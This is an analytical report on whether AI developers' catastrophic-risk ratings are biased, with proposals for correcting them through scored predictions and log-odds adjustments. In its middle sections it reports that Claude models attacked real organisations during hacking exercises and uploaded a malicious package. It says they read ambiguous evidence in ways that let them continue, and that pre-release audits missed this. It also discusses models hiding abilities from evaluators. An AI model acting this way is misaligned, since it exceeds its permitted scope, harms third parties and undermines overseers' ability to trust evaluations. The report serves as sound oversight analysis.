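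In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity and biology specialists to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted a set of safeguards.

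Nobody can yet check the accuracy of the 0.3% and 1.5% estimates. But the institute also asked when AI would match the virologists, and there is already some evidence on that question. Most of the specialists expected it to happen after 2030, whereas a test in 2025 suggested that a model had already done it.

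## Are developers' risk estimates biased?

No catastrophe has tested a developer's risk rating, so evidence of bias has to come from the smaller claims that support the rating. A developer may say that its filters cover all the traffic that needs them, that its audits would reveal a dangerous model, or that AI has not yet doubled the speed of its research. The developer or an outsider can often find out within months whether such a claim was right.

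Comparing two estimates of the same thing gives better evidence of bias than a single wrong claim, which doesn't prove it. For example, a company might restate an old rating after learning something new. A rating that rises from one model to the next doesn't prove bias either, because the models have changed. Similarly, a town's second bridge can cost more than its first even if the estimate for the first was right.

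Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic because it has published the most about its own estimates and mistakes. Its known errors are therefore not evidence that its estimates are worse than its competitors'.

### Ratings that changed

In October 2025 Anthropic rated the risk that its models would act against its intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that first assessment as practice, before the company's policy required one. Three more followed in the next ten months:

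| Assessment | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Later in 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The rating never fell. Part of the rise is probably real, since the later models are more capable. But Anthropic raised the August rating because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain, and senior staff disagreed about the change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft. The review revealed the disagreement and also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", a criticism Anthropic accepted as fair.

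The rating for automated research also rose, from "very low" to "low". In February, Anthropic thought that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to do all research and development work. Axios reports that by August the company was less sure of its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. Part of the increase therefore reflects weaker measurement, which would justify a higher rating even if the models were no more dangerous.

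### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic has retrospectively raised one of its risk ratings. In February it rated the risk of its models helping someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as very low but not negligible. In August it wrote that the risk from the same models in February had been low.

The reason was a gap in Anthropic's safeguards. Since May 2025 Anthropic had used filters that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record-keeping. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that could have stopped even an attacker with limited resources.

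Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to obtain dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

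The February estimate was still too favourable because it left out the contractor platforms, which tens of thousands of people were using to reach the models. The company wrote that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Like the Edinburgh tram's risk allowance, the estimate covered only listed risks, so checking those more carefully would not have helped.

Anthropic concluded that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar gaps existed. It had already found a second gap on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider reported that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview without its biological filters.

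### The incidents that tests and searches missed

The incidents behind the August misalignment rating happened in exercises where an evaluator hides a piece of secret information on a target computer and the model has to break in and find it. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open, and several Claude models attacked real organisations.

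On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found all four incidents but no others of similar severity. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would have about a 6% chance of finding all four. That suggests few remain among the transcripts it covered, although the scan's designers already knew what the four looked like.

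The company also withdrew its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they thought the targets were simulated. After a longer investigation it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. When Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions an incident that a faulty set-up can't explain, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute where it had been given internet access deliberately.

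These incidents matter more as evidence about the audits than about the "low" rating for catastrophic risk. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The incidents don't show that the rating is wrong, because according to Anthropic the models kept to their assigned tasks, worked alone and never tried to hide what they had done.

An audit that misses more problems provides less reassurance when it finds none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a severe hidden problem. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the audit would detect the problem 90% of the time, but only to about 5% if it would detect the problem half the time. A company that assumed the higher detection rate when the lower one was true would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about five.

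The fourth incident also took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not know about the incident when it rated the risk from that model as very low a month later.

### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's risk ratings but criticised the reasons given for them. It accepted that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but thought several supporting claims were weak, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR's confidence was based partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

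METR was more critical of the February rating for automated research, which Anthropic had supported mainly with a survey. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the survey covered 16 employees. A sample that small can easily miss a minority view. For example, if 17% of all staff thought the model could automate their work, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which made the result look slightly more reassuring.

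In May 2026 METR concluded that this evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone. It agreed with "very low" because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a whole field. The estimate was probably right, but Anthropic had not shown this when it published the report.

By November the disagreement was about Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress plausibly caused by AI. In August the company had said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, although it accepted the "low" rating.

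The private version of Anthropic's report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

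The public statement was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but it left out what mattered most to a reader, which was how likely it was that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. British sponsors whose projects are close to a required benefit-cost ratio face a similar temptation to omit uncertainty.

METR's own figure is also uncertain. Most of its team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main calculation, from an index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the remaining evidence is secret. Staff at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret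 that evidence.

Outsiders disagree about what the speed-up means. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, and notes that the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that the speed-up may have come from training models to reason at length rather than from AI agents. OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed when it introduced such models in 2024, and AI agents were then too weak to have been responsible. If Anthropic made the same jump a year later, the speed-up would continue only as long as the new training method kept producing gains, and Anthropic's August wording would look fair.

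### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters with no product to sell have also underestimated AI progress. In a tournament that began in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, to predict AI's results on several tests. When it scored the answers in 2025, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the experts had given 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%.

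The experts did better, but they erred in the same direction. The biosecurity specialists whom the institute asked to forecast when AI would match expert virologists also erred in that direction. All of these forecasts depend on the general speed of AI progress, so their errors are closer to one large error than to several independent ones.

The more recent acceleration also surprised specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected it, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He adds that the finding was consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. On this question, the developers were therefore less prone than many outsiders to underestimate the acceleration. They also benefit from saying that progress is rapid, because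 investors pay for it.

A company that underestimates future capabilities may also underestimate risk, because it expects to have more time to prepare safeguards than it will. But the size of the first error is little help in estimating the size of the second. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people who predicted near-term events more accurately did not hold clearly different views about the risk of human extinction from those who predicted them less accurately. An official who knew how far off a forecaster's benchmark predictions had been would still not know how to correct that forecaster's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

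### Evidence of caution

Developers have sometimes acted before they had proof of danger. Anthropic introduced its biological filters in May 2025 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold that required them. Two months later OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to Axios, OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model in 2026 because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities.

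Anthropic took a similar approach to sabotage risk. It promised to write a full risk report for every new frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to avoid depending on what it called "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether a model had reached the threshold.

These decisions protect the public against an underestimate, but they don't show that the estimates are accurate. A careful planner may add a generous contingency to a low estimate, but the estimate is still low. Deciding to use a safeguard also doesn't guarantee that it works, since the filters Anthropic introduced early were the ones that did not run on contractor traffic.

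A company can also become less cautious by changing its threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapon used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, the company wrote that its models may add significantly to attackers' capability but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better. But under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to report that its models had crossed the threshold, only six months after it judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet significantly help well-resourced groups.

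Developers may overstate danger too. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Claiming that a model is dangerously capable can work as advertising, so commercial pressure doesn't always lower risk estimates. It may lead a company to describe both its models as powerful and its safeguards as sufficient.

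### Are the probabilities meaningful at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject the idea of correcting these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events, as insurers have for car crashes, or a well-tested theory, as physicists have for the paths of asteroids. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard these forecasts as only personal judgements expressed in precise-looking numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%, and nobody can score either estimate for accuracy.

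Narayanan and Kapoor also expect published estimates to be too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks. That may be true of researchers in general, but it is less convincing for a company rating its own models, because the company has commercial reasons to reach a low rating and employs the people who produce it.

Their argument is strong against any percentage correction to the headline rating. If nobody can tell whether the true probability is 0.38% or 3%, adding 57% to either figure gives false precision. But the argument applies equally to an uncorrected rating of "low" that a developer uses to justify a release. It is weaker for the smaller claims, because people could check whether the filters were running and how many incidents had occurred without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

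Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, make nearly the opposite criticism. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A model may fail because the testers prompted it poorly, or because it is hiding what it can do. If they are right, a safety framework that rates risk as low because a model failed the tests conveys more confidence than the tests justify.

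Recent evaluations support part of this. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, and the model did so well that METR could not use the results to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on the trend across earlier models, some information from Anthropic, and the mistakes it saw the model make, such as choosing poor measures of success.

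Other evidence can therefore fill some of the gap, but most of it depends on the next model resembling the last, as does a correction based on past errors. If a new model could deceive its evaluators in a way that no earlier model could, past errors would not indicate how large the next error might be.

### Which way do the errors run, and how large are they?

A list of Anthropic's claims that later evidence has tested is short:

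| Claim | Later evidence | Error |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026: risk from known types of biological weapon is very low | Filters were off for contractors, and Anthropic restated the risk as low | Too favourable |
| Audits before release: no warning of severe misbehaviour | Models attacked real organisations | Too favourable |
| July: there were three incidents | Anthropic found a fourth | Too favourable |
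| July: the incidents were closer to operational failures | Anthropic found misaligned behaviour and withdrew the explanation | Too favourable |
| August: AI has not yet doubled the speed of research | METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold | Disputed |
| April: Mythos Preview is a leap in hacking ability | Epoch AI confirmed part of the claim | Possibly too alarming |
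| February: Opus 4.6 can't automate research | METR agreed after seeing later evidence | None found |

All four clear errors are in the favourable direction. If errors were equally likely in either direction, four independent errors would all be favourable about 6% of the time. But three of the four concern the same group of incidents. Counting those three as one leaves two independent errors, which would both be favourable 25% of the time.

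The list also overrepresents errors that made risk look too low, because people search harder for them. A safeguard that fails may leave evidence, and Anthropic searched millions of transcripts for it. Nobody runs a similar search for unnecessary safeguards or for safe models that a company held back. The record gives some reason to expect developers' estimates to be too favourable, as do their incentives, but it is much weaker evidence than the finding that 86% of large transport projects overran.

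The size of the bias is even less certain. The July count of incidents was 25% too low, but a percentage error in a count can't be applied to the probability of a catastrophe. The restated February rating is closer to what a regulator would need, but it isn't numerical. If "very low" means 1 in 1,000 and "low" means 1 in 100, Anthropic's first estimate was a tenth of the corrected one. If they mean 1 in 100 and 1 in 50, it was half.

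## What would a requirement on AI developers look like?

Nobody appears to have proposed a complete rule for correcting AI developers' risk estimates by the size of their past errors. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe many ways in which AI safety practice departs from established risk management, but they deliberately propose no solutions. Other researchers have suggested individual parts of such a rule. Together with the British and Basel methods, those parts give a construction with five steps, which no regulator has tried:

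1. Before each release, the developer files dated predictions whose results will be clear within months.
2. An outside body scores them.
3. The developer's past error sets a correction.
4. The regulator compares the corrected risk estimate, not the developer's own, with a limit.
5. The correction shrinks as the developer's record improves.

### Predictions that resolve within months

Correcting risk estimates for bias requires predictions whose outcomes are known, and there are few of these in AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list this shortage among the field's main weaknesses. They suggest forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, which can be checked sooner than predictions about when human-level AI will arrive.

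For a risk estimate, the useful milestones are the ones the safety argument depends on. These invented examples are all phrased so that the event is bad news:

| Subject | Filed prediction | Who would see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 5% chance that our next model scores above 80% on version 2 of a named hacking test by 1 June | The body that runs the test |
| Safeguards | 5% chance that an outside tester finds a reliable way round our biological filters within 90 days of release | The testers |
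| Incidents | 5% chance that we report more than one serious incident in the first six months | The regulator |
| Outside review | 5% chance that the reviewer rates the risk higher than we do | The reviewer |

If such events happen more often than the developer predicted, its estimates are too favourable.

Forecasts have to be worded so that no one can dispute afterwards whether they came true. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, wants them to be as precise as betting market contracts. Each would specify the conditions under which it applies, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the area covered and the part the model must have played. One example is a forecast of whether a future OpenAI model, if released without stronger biological safeguards, would contribute substantially to a biological incident within about a year that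 kills at least a million people. Such forecasts will rarely resolve, so Abaluck would test the forecasters on more frequent "validation events", such as release dates, benchmark results and security incidents short of disaster.

Abaluck suggests that, before testing its next model on automated AI research, a developer could forecast how much the model will speed up the training of a small neural network. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made this training about 52 times faster, while a skilled human made it about 4 times faster.

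The regulator could also choose what the developer has to predict. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes "prediction evaluations". A developer submits a model with its test results, and the regulator prepares further tests of the same general kind. The developer's staff read a description of the new tests in a monitored room where they can't run the model, and predict whether it will pass each one. The regulator then runs the tests. If the staff do little better than chance, they probably don't understand how far their original results generalise. The regulator could respond by asking for more testing, imposing stricter monitoring or blocking the release.

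A regulator could run the extra tests without asking the developer for predictions, an objection Chan raises to his own idea. The tests alone would be enough to learn about the model. But correcting for bias requires knowing how wrong the developer tends to be, and that can be measured from test results only if the developer committed to predictions beforehand.

Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice already have to make several statements that could be scored as predictions if each included a probability and a deadline. They must forecast when they will reach the next risk tier and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing a model would no longer hold, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They must also outline how the models they plan to develop over the next six months may differ in capability.

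### Scoring the predictions

Scoring would be difficult because AI tests keep changing. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence for forecasting milestones in AI capability, found that new versions of a benchmark didn't always keep the same scale, that testing procedures changed and that many results depended on a few sources. Outsiders often can't check private tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, notes that developers often publish results from their own tests with limited documentation.

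A filed prediction would need to specify the version of the test, the tools the model may use and how much computing power it gets. The scoring body would have to run the test itself or watch the developer run it.

The number of predictions should be manageable. The chairs who led drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. If each filed 40 predictions a year, the AI Office would have 200 to 600 to score. The chairs complained that nobody at the Office has the job of following the frontier of AI development, and asked for a foresight unit to do it. That unit could also score the predictions. It could draw on the European Commission's power to demand information and access to models, which has been in force since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

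Regulators will receive some of the results anyway. Under the EU Code, companies must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes a similar duty in California, with a limit of 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized yearly summary of these incidents, according to the California Legislature. Outsiders couldn't use the summary to score a particular company, but the office could use the incident reports to do so.

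A private reviewer could score predictions in countries with no such regulator. Anthropic already has rules for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports. A reviewer can't have a financial interest in the company, and it shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue. These conditions would also suit a reviewer that scores predictions.

### Turning past error into a correction

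Suppose a developer gives each of 40 unwelcome events a 5% chance, and five of them happen. If its probabilities were right, about two would happen on average, and five or more would happen about 5% of the time. The developer was therefore probably too optimistic, though it may have been unlucky.

The events happened 12.5% of the time, which is 2.5 times the stated rate. Multiplying every estimate by 2.5 wouldn't work, because a 50% chance would become 125%. Statisticians avoid this by correcting the odds instead. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19, and a 12.5% chance means odds of 1 to 7, so the true odds seem to have been 19 ÷ 7, or about 2.7, times the stated ones:

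corrected odds = stated odds × 2.7

This correction is called a shift in log-odds because multiplying the odds by a fixed number adds a fixed amount to their logarithm. Suppose the developer also puts the annual risk of a catastrophe from its next model at 0.5%, which is odds of 1 to 199. The correction raises the odds to 2.7 to 199, which is a risk of about 1.35%.

If the limit is 1%, the developer's own estimate passes and the corrected one fails. Under the EU Code, a developer that judges a risk unacceptable must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. The correction would therefore change what the developer must do, if the developer had to use the corrected figure.

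A requirement also needs a limit on risk. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators with democratic authority should set it, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers set their own limits implicitly when they choose their safeguards.

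In the second year, the developer files another 40 predictions at 5%, and two of the events happen, as forecast. Its combined record is now seven out of 80, which reduces the odds multiplier from 2.7 to about 1.8. The same 0.5% estimate becomes 0.91%, so the model passes. The regulator could instead count only the latest year, as the Basel backtest does, and the correction would disappear. A shorter record responds faster to better forecasting, but luck distorts it more easily because it contains fewer predictions.

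Even 40 predictions give an imprecise correction. Five events out of 40 are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 27%, so the corrected estimate could reasonably be anything from 0.4% to 3.4%. The test would also usually miss a developer whose events happen twice as often as it predicts, because that developer would have five or more events in a year only 37% of the time. With 200 predictions and an equally strict test, the regulator would detect this bias 86% of the time. These calculations assume the events are independent, which they wouldn't be if one unexpectedly capable model caused several of them.

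Pooling all developers' records would produce a larger sample sooner. A company with no record could start with the industry's average correction, then move towards one based on its own record as the outcomes of its predictions become known. New British railway projects similarly start with an uplift based on other railway projects.

### Carrying the correction over to rare events

The weakest part of this scheme is the step from 5% to 0.5%. The developer's record contains no predictions of catastrophe. It shows how often events happened when the developer called them 5% likely, and the correction assumes the same multiplier applies to much rarer events.

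Other assumptions fit the same record equally well. For example, the developer's estimates may be accurate for events it gives an even chance, but further off the more confident it becomes. The correction would then be to shrink the logarithm of the odds by about a third instead of shifting it by a fixed amount. Both methods correct a 5% estimate to 12.5%, so no number of predictions at 5% can show which is right. For a 0.5% estimate, shifting gives 1.35% and shrinking gives 2.9%. For an estimate of one in a million, shifting gives about 2.7 in a million and shrinking gives about one in 9,200, which is 40 times higher.

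Predictions at several probability levels, such as 1%, 5% and 20%, would help to choose between the methods. But checking a 1% forecast takes hundreds of predictions, and checking a forecast of one in 10,000 would take tens of thousands.

Some experimental evidence suggests that corrections can fail to transfer. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports an attempt to forecast when small neural networks would suddenly learn a task, using 466 training runs. Calibration fitted under one set of training conditions did not carry over to others. A different forecasting rule, fixed in advance, did well on ten runs of a new kind, and its predicted range contained the true result every time. So transfer is sometimes possible, but it has to be tested. These results are limited evidence about catastrophic risk, because they come from toy networks and concern when an event will happen rather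 than whether it will.

The regulator could more easily justify correcting the inputs to a risk estimate. Suppose a company claims that its filters stop 99% of dangerous requests, but filters with similar claims in the past stopped only 97%. Correcting for that error raises the share of dangerous requests that get through from 1% to 3%, which triples the estimated harm from them if the rest of the company's risk calculation is right. The correction relies on past errors in measuring the same quantity, so the regulator doesn't have to assume that errors in estimating common events also apply to rare ones.

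It would also help if the same risk model predicted both small and large harms. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a model which gives probabilities for smaller, more common disasters can be checked against how often they happen. For example, a model of AI-assisted cyberattacks might predict two attacks a year costing over $100 million and one every ten years costing over $10 billion. If six of the smaller attacks happened in the first year, the estimate for the larger ones would deserve less trust. This wouldn't work for a catastrophe with no smaller version, such as an AI system that behaves well until it can escape control.

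### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues offer a different correction, designed for estimates of very rare events. They note that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really calculating it on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

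The first part is the expert's estimate multiplied by the chance that the argument holds. The second is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

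Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the leading ones. They also examined the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that something is wrong. The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but if the Earth had not survived, nobody would be here to observe that. The collider ran for five years before two researchers pointed this out and repaired the argument.

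*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to court cases about dangerous experiments. It quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano on probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

When a risk estimate is already close to zero and turns out to be flawed, the true risk could be much higher than the estimate but only slightly lower. Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in an ordinary estimate might equally mean that the true risk is lower.

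The table compares this method with the two ways of using the developer's record. In this invented example, there is a 10% chance that the developer's safety argument is flawed and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is.

| Developer's estimate | Shifted log-odds | Shrunk log-odds | Chance of a flawed argument added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.35% | 2.9% | 0.95% |
| 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | 0.027% | 0.23% | 0.51% |
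| 1 in a million (0.0001%) | 0.00027% | 0.011% | 0.50% |

In the last column, lowering the developer's estimate from one in 10,000 to one in a million barely reduces the total risk. To reduce it much, the developer has to make its argument more reliable or show that a flaw would do less damage. For example, it could add a second argument that would hold even if the first failed. If each has an independent 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1%, and the added risk falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. Physicists did something similar for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably lack the properties needed to be dangerous, and that even dangerous ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

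Independence would be hard to achieve in AI. Barnett and Thiergart identify two premises behind many safety arguments. One is that a model that doesn't show a dangerous ability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm. The other is that evaluators will notice warning signs before a dangerous ability appears. If a model could hide its abilities, both premises might fail together, along with every argument that relied on them.

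A record of resolved predictions is most useful for estimating the chance that a safety argument is flawed. A safety argument rests on claims such as "our filters cover all outside users", and a scorer can count how often claims of that kind turn out to be false. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and knows from past results that such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20. They worked through a fragment of a safety argument about cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each part, because 95% confidence in each part would give only about 70% confidence in the whole.

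The record doesn't include the other number, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone would claim to know it for the Large Hadron Collider. Anthropic's missing filters show that an important claim can fail without any known harm, so the number may often be small. A regulator could instead calculate how small it would have to be to meet a given risk limit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative limit of a one in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, the chance of such an event given a flaw would have to be below one in a million per year. A developer that couldn't defend a figure that low couldn't claim to meet the limit, even if its own risk estimate was below it.

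Using both corrections in full could count the same error twice. If the developer's predictions failed because its safety argument was flawed, a multiplier based on those failures already includes some of the risk that the formula adds. Officials following the British guidance have the same problem when they add an uplift to an estimate that already allows for risk.

### What to do with a verbal rating

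A correction factor such as 2.7 can't be applied to a risk described only as "low". The simplest solution is to require developers to attach a range of probabilities to each word they use to describe risk. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, recommend bands that each cover a factor of ten, because the data can't support anything more precise. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives probabilities instead of phrases such as "significant risk", because numbers communicate more and make disagreement more productive.

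Suppose "low" means between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and "moderate" means between one in 1,000 and one in 100. Multiplying the odds by 2.7 moves an estimate of one in 5,000 to about one in 1,850, which is still low, but moves one in 2,000 to about one in 740, which is moderate. If the developer gives only the word "low", the regulator can't tell whether the corrected estimate would be low or moderate. It could assume the top of the range, so that every "low" from a developer with a poor record became "moderate". That would overcorrect many estimates, but a developer could avoid it by giving a number.

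A company's record can show what it means by "moderate confidence" of meeting a goal, but not what it means by a "low" risk of catastrophe. Where a company gives verdicts instead of ratings, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do, a scorer could count how many the company or an outsider later reversed. If two in 20 were reversed within a year, a rough starting estimate of the chance that the next one is wrong would be 10%.

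### Four forms of the requirement

Besides using a backtest, a regulator could correct a developer's estimate by setting a fixed uplift, making the developer plan for a bad case, or getting a second estimate from someone else.

| Form | Data it needs | Who would run it | Where it could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed uplift | Past errors of similar estimates from many developers | A regulator that publishes the figures | The safety margin in the EU Code |
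| High percentile | The developer's own range of estimates | The developer, with an outside check | The EU Code's rules on estimating risk, or a developer's framework |
| Backtest multiplier | Dozens or hundreds of resolved predictions per developer | A scoring body such as the EU's AI Office | The EU safety margin, or the review of past reports in Anthropic's policy |
| Independent second estimate | Access to models, staff and internal evidence | Outside evaluators or a government institute | External review in Anthropic's policy, or outside evaluation under the EU Code |

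**A fixed uplift** would be the easiest to apply, but nobody has the data to set one for the probability of catastrophe. It would suit test results better. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends a safety buffer below each capability threshold, in case the developer's tests haven't brought out everything the model can do. Buhl and colleagues sketch a buffer that allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, as well as some further training. A regulator could base the size of the buffer on observed errors by testing models at release and again a year later. If scores rose by eight points on average, a model would count as having reached a threshold of 85% when it scored 77%.

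**A high percentile** requires no record of past errors. The developer gives a range for the risk and plans for a value near the top, as a cautious funder does with a P80 budget. Suppose its middle estimate is 0.1% a year and it sees a 10% chance that the true figure is above 1%. A P90 rule would make it plan for a risk of 1%. The choice of percentile matters more than it does for railways because the ranges are so wide. If the uncertainty is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the probability-weighted average risk is about 0.5%. The P80 value is only about 0.45%, so even a P80 rule would give a figure below the average.

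Developers already do something similar when they can't rule out a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with GPT-5 Thinking. But the developer supplies the range. If the developer is overconfident, the range will be too narrow and the high percentile too low, as happened with the P90 allowance for the Edinburgh tram.

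**A backtest multiplier** rewards improvement and, unlike the other forms, responds to each developer's own errors. It also has the clearest basis in an existing text, because the EU Code refers to past accuracy in its safety margin. Companies must describe the margin in the report they give the AI Office before release. They must also update that report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The Office could issue guidance that a company with no scored predictions can't use its historical accuracy to justify a small margin.

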